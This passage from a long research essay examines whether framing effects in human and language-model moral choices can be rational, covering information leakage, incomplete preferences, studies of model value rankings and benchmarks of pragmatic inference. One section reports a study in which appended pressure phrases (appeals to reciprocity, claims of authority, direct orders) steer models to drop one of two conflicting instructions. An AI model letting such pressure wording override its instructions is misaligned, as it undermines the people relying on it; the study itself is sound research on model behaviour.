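When the players' interests clashed, the speakers' wording no longer depended on which cup was fuller, and the listeners stopped drawing conclusions from it. However, the competitive rounds always came second, and players found out after each round whether the guess was right, so listeners may have either foreseen that the speaker would stop helping or learned it by losing.

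A follow-up with 49 pairs also raises doubts about the cooperative rounds. In the follow-up, listeners had to say whether the other cup was fuller or emptier than the target. Pairs settled on the reverse code, in which "full" meant that the target was the emptier cup, as often as on the usual one. Some of the original pattern may therefore have come from matching "full" in the message with "fuller" in the answer. The dice and pouring experiments are better evidence of people's ordinary habits.

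Trust in the speaker also matters outside such games. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher report in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that framing effects shrink when people distrust the source of the wording. This is hard to explain if people react only to how pleasant or unpleasant the words sound, since "missed" sounds equally bad from a speaker they distrust.

### Two conditions for defending a shift

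McKenzie and colleagues set two conditions for using leakage to defend a framing effect, so showing that wording can carry information isn't enough. Speakers must choose between the wordings in a regular way, and whatever leads them to choose a wording must also justify the choice listeners make when they hear it.

The computer that picks words at random fails the condition about regularity. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" is an example of a failure of justification. It states that the two groups are equal, but its wording makes boys the standard that girls have to meet. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 people a report saying that girls and boys do equally well at maths. The report used sentences like this one, in one order or the other. They then asked which group was naturally more skilled.

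Among people who did not mention these sentences when asked what had influenced them, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did mention them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Holmes and colleagues gave people a separate task about journalists who privately believed a stereotype that new research had contradicted. People who were better at matching these journalists' beliefs to their sentences were more likely to say that the group used as the standard was better at maths.

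These readers may well have been right about what a speaker who uses such a sentence tends to believe, but their conclusion about boys and girls was unreasonable. The report drew on the test scores of about seven million students, and a speaker's stereotype is not a good reason to set that evidence aside. People can notice an implication without accepting it. A second experiment suggested that people who recognised the sentences' influence discounted the implication only when it involved a real stereotype.

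To defend a framing effect as rational, one must also show that the wording supports a shift in the direction observed. If doctors say "die" mainly when a treatment is worse than the alternatives, hearing "die" can justify refusing the treatment but not accepting it.

### What could the wording of a moral question reveal?

Suppose a nurse suspects that a colleague drinks before work. The nurse describes what she has seen and asks either "Should I report her?" or "Should I keep this to myself?" If those are her only options, both questions are about the same decision. An adviser, whether a friend or a language model, might be more likely to recommend reporting after one question than after the other. Anyone defending that difference as a rational inference would have to say what the adviser learned from the wording.

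The adviser might have learned something about the facts from the wording. Perhaps nurses who have seen something serious tend to assume that they ought to report it, and ask whether they may keep quiet. "Should I keep this to myself?" would then be evidence of a more serious problem, which is a good reason to report the colleague. But it is equally plausible that nurses ask "Should I report her?" only once the evidence is strong enough to make them consider it. The two explanations would justify shifts in opposite directions, so neither is a defence until someone finds out how people actually phrase the question. Researchers could test this in the same way as with the research teams, by giving people strong or weak evidence against a colleague and seeing which question they ask.

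A reader can infer much less from the wording of Switch, because the dilemma stipulates how many people will live or die. People asking about their own lives leave out most of what they know, so a reader can learn more from their choice of words.

The wording might instead reveal which way the nurse is leaning. This is probably the easiest thing to infer, but it is harder to say how the adviser should use it. If she is choosing between two acceptable options, the adviser has a good reason to recommend the one she prefers. If she wants to know whether keeping quiet would be wrong, her leaning counts only as far as her judgement is reliable, and it may be less reliable if she is afraid of the row that speaking up would cause. She might also count the same evidence twice. If the adviser infers her opinion from her wording and repeats it as advice, she may mistake it for independent support and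 become overconfident.

A person's wording may also carry information about local norms. Someone who asks "Is it rude to refuse a second helping?" rather than "Is it polite to refuse a second helping?" may be somewhere where refusing food causes offence. That would be a good reason to advise them to accept, because what counts as rude depends largely on what the hosts expect. But if someone's way of asking about an inflated insurance claim suggests that everyone they know inflates theirs, that norm may explain why they see nothing wrong with doing the same, but it does little to show that the claim would be honest.

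## Can a shift be reasonable when the words carry no information?

Information leakage can't justify a shift when the wording reveals nothing relevant, as may be true of the disease problem. A second defence of framing effects covers such cases. If a person's values don't rank the options, either choice is permissible, even if the wording determines which one they choose.

### Better, worse, equal or unranked

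This defence depends on denying completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Without completeness, a person can leave two options unranked, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone exactly indifferent between a job as a teacher and a job as an engineer should prefer teaching if the school offers one more dollar a year. Most people who are torn between two careers would still be torn after the extra dollar, so they did not value the jobs equally to begin with.

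McKenzie and colleagues give an example with numbers. Write (*x*, *y*) for an option that scores *x* on one attribute and *y* on another. For a hospital policy, the attributes might be how well it protects patients and how far it respects their wishes. The chooser gives the first attribute between two and three times as much weight as the second, but their values don't settle the exact figure. If the weight is *w*, an option is worth *wx* + *y*. The difference in value between (5, 5) and (4, 6) is

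(5*w* + 5) − (4*w* + 6) = *w* − 1,

which is positive for every weight between 2 and 3, so (5, 5) is better. The difference between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5) is

(5*w* + 5) − (4*w* + 7.5) = *w* − 2.5,

which is negative if the weight is 2 and positive if it is 3. The chooser's values therefore leave these two options unranked. Improving (4, 7.5) to (4, 7.6) changes the difference to *w* − 2.6, which can still be positive or negative. The second score has to rise above 8 before the improved option beats (5, 5) at every weight.

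A chooser who takes (5, 5) under one wording and (4, 7.5) under another shows a framing effect but never passes over a better option. Taking (4, 6) instead of (5, 5) would be an error under any wording.

The case against framing effects depends on completeness, which almost guarantees that one option is best when combined with transitivity and the rarity of exact ties. McKenzie and colleagues see no good argument for requiring completeness. It implies, for instance, that you would be indifferent between having a hat and having some exact amount of money, down to the smallest fraction of a cent. They think a theory of rational choice can't determine how precise your values should be, just as it can't determine what you should value.

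Choosing between unranked options several times in a row can still leave someone worse off. They might swap (4, 7.6) for (5, 5), then swap that for (4, 7.5). Each swap is between unranked options, but the final option is definitely worse than the first. McKenzie and colleagues accept that individually harmless choices can add up to harm, and suggest that people protect themselves by treating an arbitrary first choice as a guide to later ones. A language model with no memory of its earlier choices can't easily do the same across conversations.

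### Imprecise values and conflicting values

The chooser with a weight between 2 and 3 has imprecise values. Incompleteness can also come from conflicting values. The standard example, from Jean-Paul Sartre, is a student in occupied France who is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. His duty as a citizen clearly favours leaving and his duty as a son clearly favours staying, but he has no principle for deciding between them.

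Sher and McKenzie argue in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that if values are merely imprecise, a framing effect in a single choice is neither good nor bad, provided the person never picks an option that their values rank lower. If values conflict, different wordings might help. The student needs to appreciate that staying is both "looking after your mother" and "leaving the fighting to others" to understand his choice. He still has to decide, however, and Sher and McKenzie admit that formal theories of choice do not explain which ways of reconciling conflicting values are rational.

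A person can find a choice difficult even when their values favour one option, perhaps because the facts are too complicated for them to work out which. Difficulty in choosing therefore doesn't prove that the options are unranked. If such a person chooses differently under two wordings, one of the choices is worse by their own values, even if it is understandable.

### Can you prefer each option to the other?

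The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks a rational person can prefer one outcome to another under one description and reverse that preference under another, while knowing that both descriptions refer to the same outcomes. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, describes one of Bermúdez's examples. Macbeth would rather fulfill his duty to King Duncan than murder him. But he would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution, and he knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

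His main argument is that some reasons have force only under a particular description. The appeal of acting bravely may fade once Macbeth thinks of the act in neutral terms. If so, Macbeth can't always weigh his reasons by translating them into neutral terms, because some of them would lose their force.

Several critics think ordinary preferences can explain these examples. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, compares them to a preference for coffee over tea. That preference holds all else being equal, so you can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without contradicting yourself. Macbeth can likewise prefer duty to murder and boldness to retreat in general. But when he considers this particular act with everything it involves, he should reach one verdict, whatever he calls the act. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly object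 that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes, which people trade off all the time.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, argues against the idea that people have preferences only about outcomes under a description. Someone who didn't know that two descriptions referred to the same outcome could reasonably treat them differently. But the people in Bermúdez's examples do know, so it is hard to maintain that each of their preferences is about the outcome under only one description.

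Dohrn objects that if someone deliberately does one thing rather than another, they don't prefer the other thing. On this view, when Macbeth kills Duncan, he may wish he didn't have to, but he doesn't still prefer not to. Bermúdez points to Macbeth's remorse, but a change of mind or a lingering wish would explain that too. Bermúdez has also replied that people in such conflicts may not be acting fully deliberately, but Dohrn thinks this makes it harder to call them rational.

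These objections are strong against the claim that Macbeth prefers each option to the other, but much weaker against the defence based on incomplete preferences. Lau assumes that one option is better overall, but perhaps neither is for Sartre's student. If so, the student can leave or stay without preferring the alternative, which is all that Dohrn requires of a deliberate choice.

### Do people regard their own shifts as errors?

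Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In 1993 Frisch reported that, among people who had changed their answer between the two wordings, 69% in one experiment said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same, but only 47% did in another.

McKenzie and colleagues gave people arguments as well as asking for their opinions. One experiment described a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that it leaves 20% sick. Participants also saw a pie chart of the results. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for description invariance, an argument about information leakage or both made no significant difference.

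In the second experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% of participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. They then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had responded differently gave an average of 6.4, and the others 3.3. After participants read arguments for and against, these averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4, and only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

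The third experiment is the most relevant to incomplete preferences, because it used a version of the disease problem. Support for the sure programme was 71% under the "saved" wording and 55% under the "die" wording, and about 20% of people changed their choice. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who had changed rated changing at 1.3, and the others rated it at 0.1. This time the argument against invariance was that a person might reasonably want to guarantee some survivors or to keep open the chance of saving everyone, and that each description might bring out a different one of these conflicting aims. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much effect.

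These results undermine the claim that people who show framing effects generally wish they didn't. They are weaker evidence that the shifts are reasonable, since people may defend what they have just done. The figures from the third experiment cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues note that Nielsen and Rehbeck used a different method in 2022 and got rather different results.

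### Do models rank moral values at all?

If a model's choices followed one firm ranking, a choice reversed by a change of wording would be an error by the model's own standard. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such rankings in five models widely used in early 2026. They showed each model pairs of brief descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description involved a violation of one of seven principles, such as avoiding physical harm, being fair or being loyal. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and the experiment used six sets of descriptions at different levels of severity, each with the options in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

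Wasson and colleagues measured directly, rather than by sampling answers, the probability that each model gave to answering "1" or "2". They then compared these probabilities with three standards of transitive choice.

| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
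| Mixture | Probabilities that could come from drawing one of several rankings each time | 13 of 60 |

The mixture standard doesn't require any one ranking to dominate, but it does limit how the probabilities can combine. For any three principles, it requires

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

Suppose a model always judges *x* worse than *y*, and *y* worse than *z*. Under the mixture standard, every ranking it draws must then rank *x* as worse than *z*, so it must always judge *x* worse than *z*. If it does so only half the time, it meets the weak standard but fails the mixture standard.

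GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty standard in six. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and the second least bad after it.

Averaging each model's 12 sets hid this. In Wasson and colleagues' averages, four of the five models met both the weak and the mixture standards, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

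If values can be incomplete, leaving some options unranked, Wasson and colleagues go too far in concluding that nobody is entitled to say a model weighs moral values when no ranking fits its choices. A model that has to choose between unranked options might pick *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x* without picking an option it ranks lower. Incompleteness justifies Grok's reversal less convincingly. With the options in one order, Grok ranked disloyalty as worse than physical harm, although human raters had judged the physical harm more severe in every set. However, all five models answered without first reasoning through the problem, so models that deliberate might do better.

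### One ranking or several?

A model might instead have several coherent rankings and use different ones for different answers, which would be the closest thing in a model to the student's conflicting duties. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with one. On these dilemmas, six of the seven language models seemed to have more than one ranking.

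This conflicts with the poor results for mixtures in Wasson and colleagues' study. The conflict may be partly because Chawla and colleagues appear to have fitted their rankings to answers pooled across several prompts and both orders, and pooling made mixtures fit in the other study. They found that the inconsistencies remained when the prompt and order stayed the same, but that doesn't show that a mixture explains them.

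Even a good fit might not reveal conflicting values. Several models also seemed to have multiple rankings of American cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some rankings and 41st in another, though it is 19th. Ranking cities by population has a correct answer, so the multiple rankings come from confusion about facts. Multiple moral rankings could likewise come from confusion about the cases.

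### What happens when one option improves?

The slight-improvement test is another way to look for unranked options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a version of it to 16 model configurations in *Incoherent Values?*. They started with 100 statements describing possible outcomes and used three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. As a statement improves, a model with coherent and complete preferences should choose it at least as often. On average, the rate at which models chose the statement rose or stayed level across all seven versions in only 59.5% of sequences. The models could tell which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when asked to compare them directly.

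Ajayi and colleagues treat each dip as incoherence, but incomplete preferences allow some dips. If a statement and its improved version are both unranked against a third statement, a model can choose the original over the third and the third over the improved version. The results by topic fit this explanation. Without reasoning, models were least consistent about personal freedom (38%) and religion (40%), where values often conflict, and most consistent about life and species (68%). Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, which suggests that some dips were errors that reasoning could correct. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

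In most individual choices, a model chose the same statement nearly every time. But models can give firm answers even when no ranking exists, so this consistency doesn't prove that the model has a firm preference. In an experiment in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models read a description of someone's preferences and compared bundles of items. When the preferences didn't rank the bundles, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they got every matching comparison right when the preferences did rank them. The experiment tested reasoning about other people's preferences, but a model that misses gaps in those may also sound certain when its own values don't settle a choice.

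### When the wording always breaks the tie

A model that always recommends the safe programme after "saved" and the gamble after "die" isn't breaking ties at random, but that alone doesn't refute the defence. Someone who always takes the left-hand one of two unranked jars of jam makes no error unless they keep doing so when the right-hand jar is clearly better. Researchers can test a model for the same error by improving the option that the wording disfavours. A small improvement may not change the model's choice, but a large one should. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flip most in ambiguous cases, as this defence predicts, although a model that was merely bad at hard cases would produce the same pattern.

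A fixed habit also matters more when one model answers many people. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients get a scarce treatment. Two doctors submit equally strong cases, one describing the patient's chance of survival and the other the chance of death. If the model always favors the survival wording, the second patient loses because of something that has nothing to do with who should get the treatment, even though either choice would have been permissible. A lottery would give both patients an equal chance. A doctor who discovers the habit can also exploit it by wording cases to match.

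This objection is weaker when the model gives advice about a person's own life. If one person is told to stay and another in the same position is told to leave, both can have received acceptable advice, and neither has taken anything from the other. Giving everyone the same answer also has a drawback, because it spreads one arbitrary choice across a very large number of people. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and others that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, but add that a single consistent ranking may be better where a strict protocol applies.

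An adviser can also say that the considerations don't settle the matter, explain what favours each option and let the person choose. This treats people equally without pretending there is one right answer. But it works only if the model can recognise when options are unranked, and the experiment with bundles suggests models are bad at this.

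## Can language models infer what a speaker means by a choice of words?

When a nurse asks "Should I keep this to myself?", her wording helps an adviser only if the adviser has some sense of why people ask that question and not another. To defend a language model's changed advice as a rational inference, one has to show that the model can draw such inferences when asked, that it also draws them unprompted, and that they cause the change in its advice. There is strong evidence that the best models can draw these inferences when asked, weaker evidence that models draw them unprompted, and almost no evidence on whether they explain models' moral choices.

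### Meaning more than you say

An implicature is something a speaker implies without stating it. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." You would probably conclude that the performance was dull. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers try to cooperate by being truthful, informative, relevant and brief. Betsy's reply was less informative than praise would have been, which suggests that she had no praise to give.

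Some implicatures usually come with a particular word. "Some students passed" suggests that not all did, because a speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all". But the speaker can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, they all did", without contradicting the original statement.

### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The Rational Speech Act model turns Grice's idea into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic version as three layers of reasoning. A literal listener, L₀, rules out any situation in which the words would be false. A speaker, S₁, favours words that would lead this listener to the right situation. A pragmatic listener, L₁, then asks in which situations the speaker would have been likely to choose those words. For words *u* and a situation *s*:

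L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × T(*u*, *s*)

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)])

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. P(*s*) is how likely the situation seemed beforehand, and T(*u*, *s*) is 1 if the words are true in it and 0 if they are false. C(*u*) is a penalty for using the words, based for example on their length, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful ones.

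Suppose there are three objects on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who wants you to pick one of them may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All four words take equal effort to say, α is 1, and each object is equally likely to be the target. If the speaker says "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of ½.

A speaker who means the blue circle has a better option, because "circle" would identify it for certain. That makes "circle" twice as useful as "blue", so the speaker says "circle" with probability ⅔ and "blue" with probability ⅓. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally useful, so the speaker says "blue" with probability ½. After hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of

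½ / (½ + ⅓) = 0.6.

But the basic model can't explain information leakage. "85% survive" and "15% die" are true in exactly the same situations, so they have the same effect on the literal listener. The speaker might prefer one because it takes less effort to say, but that preference would be equally strong in every situation, so the pragmatic listener would learn nothing from it. Leakage occurs only if the speaker's preference depends on something else, such as whether the survival rate is higher than usual. The listener can then use Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation, to infer the usual rate. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions like this, in which listeners also infer what a speaker finds relevant or expected.

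The usual tests of implicature provide limited evidence about framing. A model may infer "not all" from "some" but still be unable to predict when doctors say "die" rather than "survive".

### How well models do when asked

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person's clue was "early winter", and people who saw it guessed 76 on average. The test had 100 such problems, each with guesses from 40 people. The largest models came close to human accuracy, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. But the models' guesses were less spread out than people's, so the models may have been too confident about what a clue meant.

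Models did less well as speakers, which matters because a pragmatic listener needs some idea of how speakers choose their words. With clues from Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, people's average guess missed the target by 15.5 points, compared with 9.0 for human clues. The error fell to 11.9 when Qiu and colleagues had the model produce several clues and favour those that a simulated listener would understand. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, found that a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, tended to favour literal descriptions of furniture over the more concise ones that a Rational Speech Act speaker would choose.

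Newer models do better at recovering meaning from conversation. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin Chinese, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests and five other kinds of language use. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 93% in both languages, while Llama 3.2 3B averaged 51% in English and 36% in Chinese. The hardest questions used longer dialogue from television comedies. The English results for three of the models, and for ten native speakers, were:

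| | Humour | Irony | Breaking a conversational rule to imply something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 48% | 47% |

Gemini did better than the native speakers on all three, even though Cao and colleagues had turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning. When models made mistakes, they took words literally more often than people did. Literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors on Chinese irony, compared with 15% of people's, though the difference was much smaller for English irony (54% and 45%).

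*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) found the opposite mistake, reading too much into words. Arai and Ren kept a question the same and changed who asked it and in what circumstances. "Don't you feel cold?" means "please close the window" when a timid guest says it to a host sitting by a draught, but it could be a rebuke or an offer elsewhere. Models chose among five meanings, and the right answer was the one at least four out of five people had chosen. On 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, compared with 88% for people. Arai and Ren had selected these items partly because people disagreed with the meaning a model had originally written for each one, so the gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary conversation. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

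Many of the errors were uncharitable interpretations. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a friendly offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A model that reads moral questions this way might infer guilt or bad faith from an innocent phrase, and its advice would then be based on a bad inference about what the speaker meant.

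The two benchmarks' results are compatible because the tests offered different kinds of wrong answer, which partly determine the kinds of mistake a model can make. Together, the benchmarks show that the best models can often infer what a speaker means when asked, but not that these models give each cue the right weight.

### Longer reasoning can make readings more literal

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that whether models get better at inferring a speaker's meaning with more time to think depends on the kind of implicature. They varied how long models reasoned before answering questions such as whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. With high rather than minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 drew the usual inference from "some" 21 percentage points less often, and the inference from "or" to "not both" 19 points less often.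 In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning had a similar effect on at least one of the two inferences.

Kou and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short at different points and made it answer, to see where its interpretation changed. Qwen3 8B inferred "not all" from "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 1% after it finished reasoning. It often started with the everyday interpretation and then dropped it, apparently because "some" is still true if the answer is "all".

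The pattern isn't universal. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some", and for Claude models, the direction of the effect depended on the answer format. Reasoning also helped several models with implicatures that depend on the situation, such as the implied "no" when someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves".

If a model's framing effect shrinks when it reasons for longer, the reasoning may have corrected an error, or it may have led the model to discard information that the wording carried, much as Qwen3 discarded "not all". The smaller effect alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

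### Inference without being asked

A multiple-choice question about what someone meant prompts the model to look for a hidden meaning. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, avoided this by giving models instructions for building with coloured blocks. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then says "stack two blocks", the natural inference is that these should be blue too. When the speaker was one for whom such inferences were always right, GPT-5.1 made them in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 89%, without examples or instructions about how to fill in missing details. But the models had to choose a colour to build anything, whereas a model can answer a moral question without inferring anything about the asker.

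Models also seem to form impressions of users when the task doesn't require it. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that editing a message changed a model's internal estimates of the writer's traits. Adding emojis moved its estimate of gender by an average of 0.62 on a log-odds scale, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Such impressions could affect a model's moral advice when a different person narrates the same dilemma, but the experiment didn't test this.

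In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied what models did rather than what they inferred. They gave five open models two incompatible instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces productivity. Given only these instructions, the models tried to follow both in 75% to 97% of cases. Geng and colleagues then tested the effect of putting a short phrase before the second instruction. One example was "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with:". They tried 400 phrases, none of which changed the task itself.

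The phrases led models to follow only the second instruction 27% to 64% of the time on average, with Mistral 7B the lowest and one of the Qwen models the highest. Appeals to reciprocity, claims of authority and direct orders to prioritise the task worked best. The top ten phrases worked 74% to 85% of the time, and the bottom ten less than 11%. The strongest kinds of phrase were mostly the same across models.

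Some of this may be sensible, since someone who attaches a plea to one of two conflicting requests probably cares more about that one. But nonsense text in the same place made the Qwen models follow only the second instruction in 42% of cases. Meaningful phrases raised this to 60% and 64% for the two models, so much of the shift didn't depend on what the phrase meant. Geng and colleagues say the remaining influence could be a bias or a form of social calibration learned from human writing, and leave the mechanism open. Their results show that models respond to how people ask, but don't show that the models first infer what the asker wants.

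### When a speaker turns out to be unreliable

A good listener should stop drawing an inference that keeps proving wrong. Bila and colleagues tested this with a second speaker, "Literal Lisa". Her explicit instructions were always accurate, but the natural inference from what she left out was wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. The reliable speaker, "Pragmatic Pia", also gave 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn the difference between the speakers.

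The models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and their ratings were lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. They remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they weren't treating everything she said as unreliable. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also made the natural inference less often with Lisa (79% and 70%), while Claude stayed at 92%.

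In another version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. A model whose guess has a probability *p* of being right can expect

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

points from guessing. Asking first gives it 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it should ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. The natural inference was always right with Pia and right a third of the time with Lisa. A model that had worked this out would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

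| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

None of the models came close to this pattern. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it did not ask her any questions. Gemini asked both speakers about almost every incomplete instruction. In a similar task, people who asked any questions did so in 37% of trials with the literal speaker and 28% with the pragmatic one, even though they received no answers.

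People don't always discount arbitrary wording either. In Leong's experiments, they responded to "made" and "missed" just as strongly when a computer had picked the word at random. A model might likewise identify a wording as arbitrary and still give advice that depends on it.

### Inference or word association?

Perhaps models don't infer anything about speakers. In the text they learn from, "die" often appears near danger and loss, and this association could change a model's choice without any reasoning about why someone used the word. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation of prompting that doesn't involve the speaker, in which a prompt changes which parts of the input stand out and what kind of problem the model treats the input as.

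Association and inference can be hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same answer. If writers tend to say "half empty" about glasses that used to be full, a model can learn to associate the phrase with a falling water level without inferring why writers use it. Qiu and colleagues think models can learn much of pragmatics this way, though explicit reasoning about listeners still helps models choose clues. They also found that models often compared a clue with alternatives when writing out their reasoning, which looks more like inference.

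A learned association isn't automatically an error. The defence based on information leakage requires speakers to choose their words consistently, for reasons that justify the listener's choice. An association that tracks those reasons can help a model give good advice in ordinary conversation, even if the model never represents the speaker's thoughts. Leong suggests that human inferences from wording are fast and mostly unconscious, so many of them may work the same way. An association with how unpleasant a word sounds is harder to defend, because the unpleasantness may have nothing to do with why the speaker chose the word.

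The two explanations make different predictions when the words stay the same but the speaker's situation changes. Simovic and Chambers use this to study pronouns. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", readers usually take "she" to be Sally. If Mary asks her tutor instead, they take "she" to be Mary. Reasoning about who needs the information can explain both readings, while a fixed preference for the subject of the sentence can't. Similarly, GPT-5.1 and Gemini responded differently to Pia's and Lisa's incomplete instructions, so a fixed habit of repeating the last colour can't fully explain their behaviour, though Claude's choices are easier to explain as a habit.

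### Do these inferences cause moral choices?

Searches found no study that asks language models what "survive" or "die" implies about the usual survival rate. Sher and McKenzie's question for people would be easy to adapt. A researcher could describe a new treatment to a model by its survival or mortality rate, then ask whether more patients survived under the old one. Chandramouli and Gernand recorded which programme the models chose under each wording and which information cards they opened, but neither measure shows what the models took the wording to imply.

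Even a model that answered this question correctly might not use the answer when making a choice. GPT-5.1 distinguished between Pia and Lisa in its confidence ratings but not in its questions. None of these studies of pragmatic ability tests whether an inference causes a moral choice. To test that, researchers would have to change the inference while keeping the dilemma's wording the same, then see whether the choice changes.

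The missing evidence matters most for the outbreak dilemma, where "die" would have to suggest something that favours the gamble in particular. Inference is more plausible for the nurse's question, since her wording could suggest how serious the problem is or what she hopes to hear. But one of her two questions uses "report" and the other "keep this to myself", and a model could respond to those words without inferring anything about her.

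## What happens when a moral question is put the other way round?

A yes–no bias is a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" whichever way a question is put. Suppose you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. You could be asked whether you would leave the call to help, or whether you would stay on the call rather than help. If you answer "no" to both, you have rejected your only two options. The example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, an article about language models that tend to answer this way.

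### People and models on the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people in three studies and looks for the source of the differences in a fourth. In Study 1, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 faced the same 22 problems as 285 people from a representative US sample. Nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, in which a moral rule conflicts with the option that does more good overall, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

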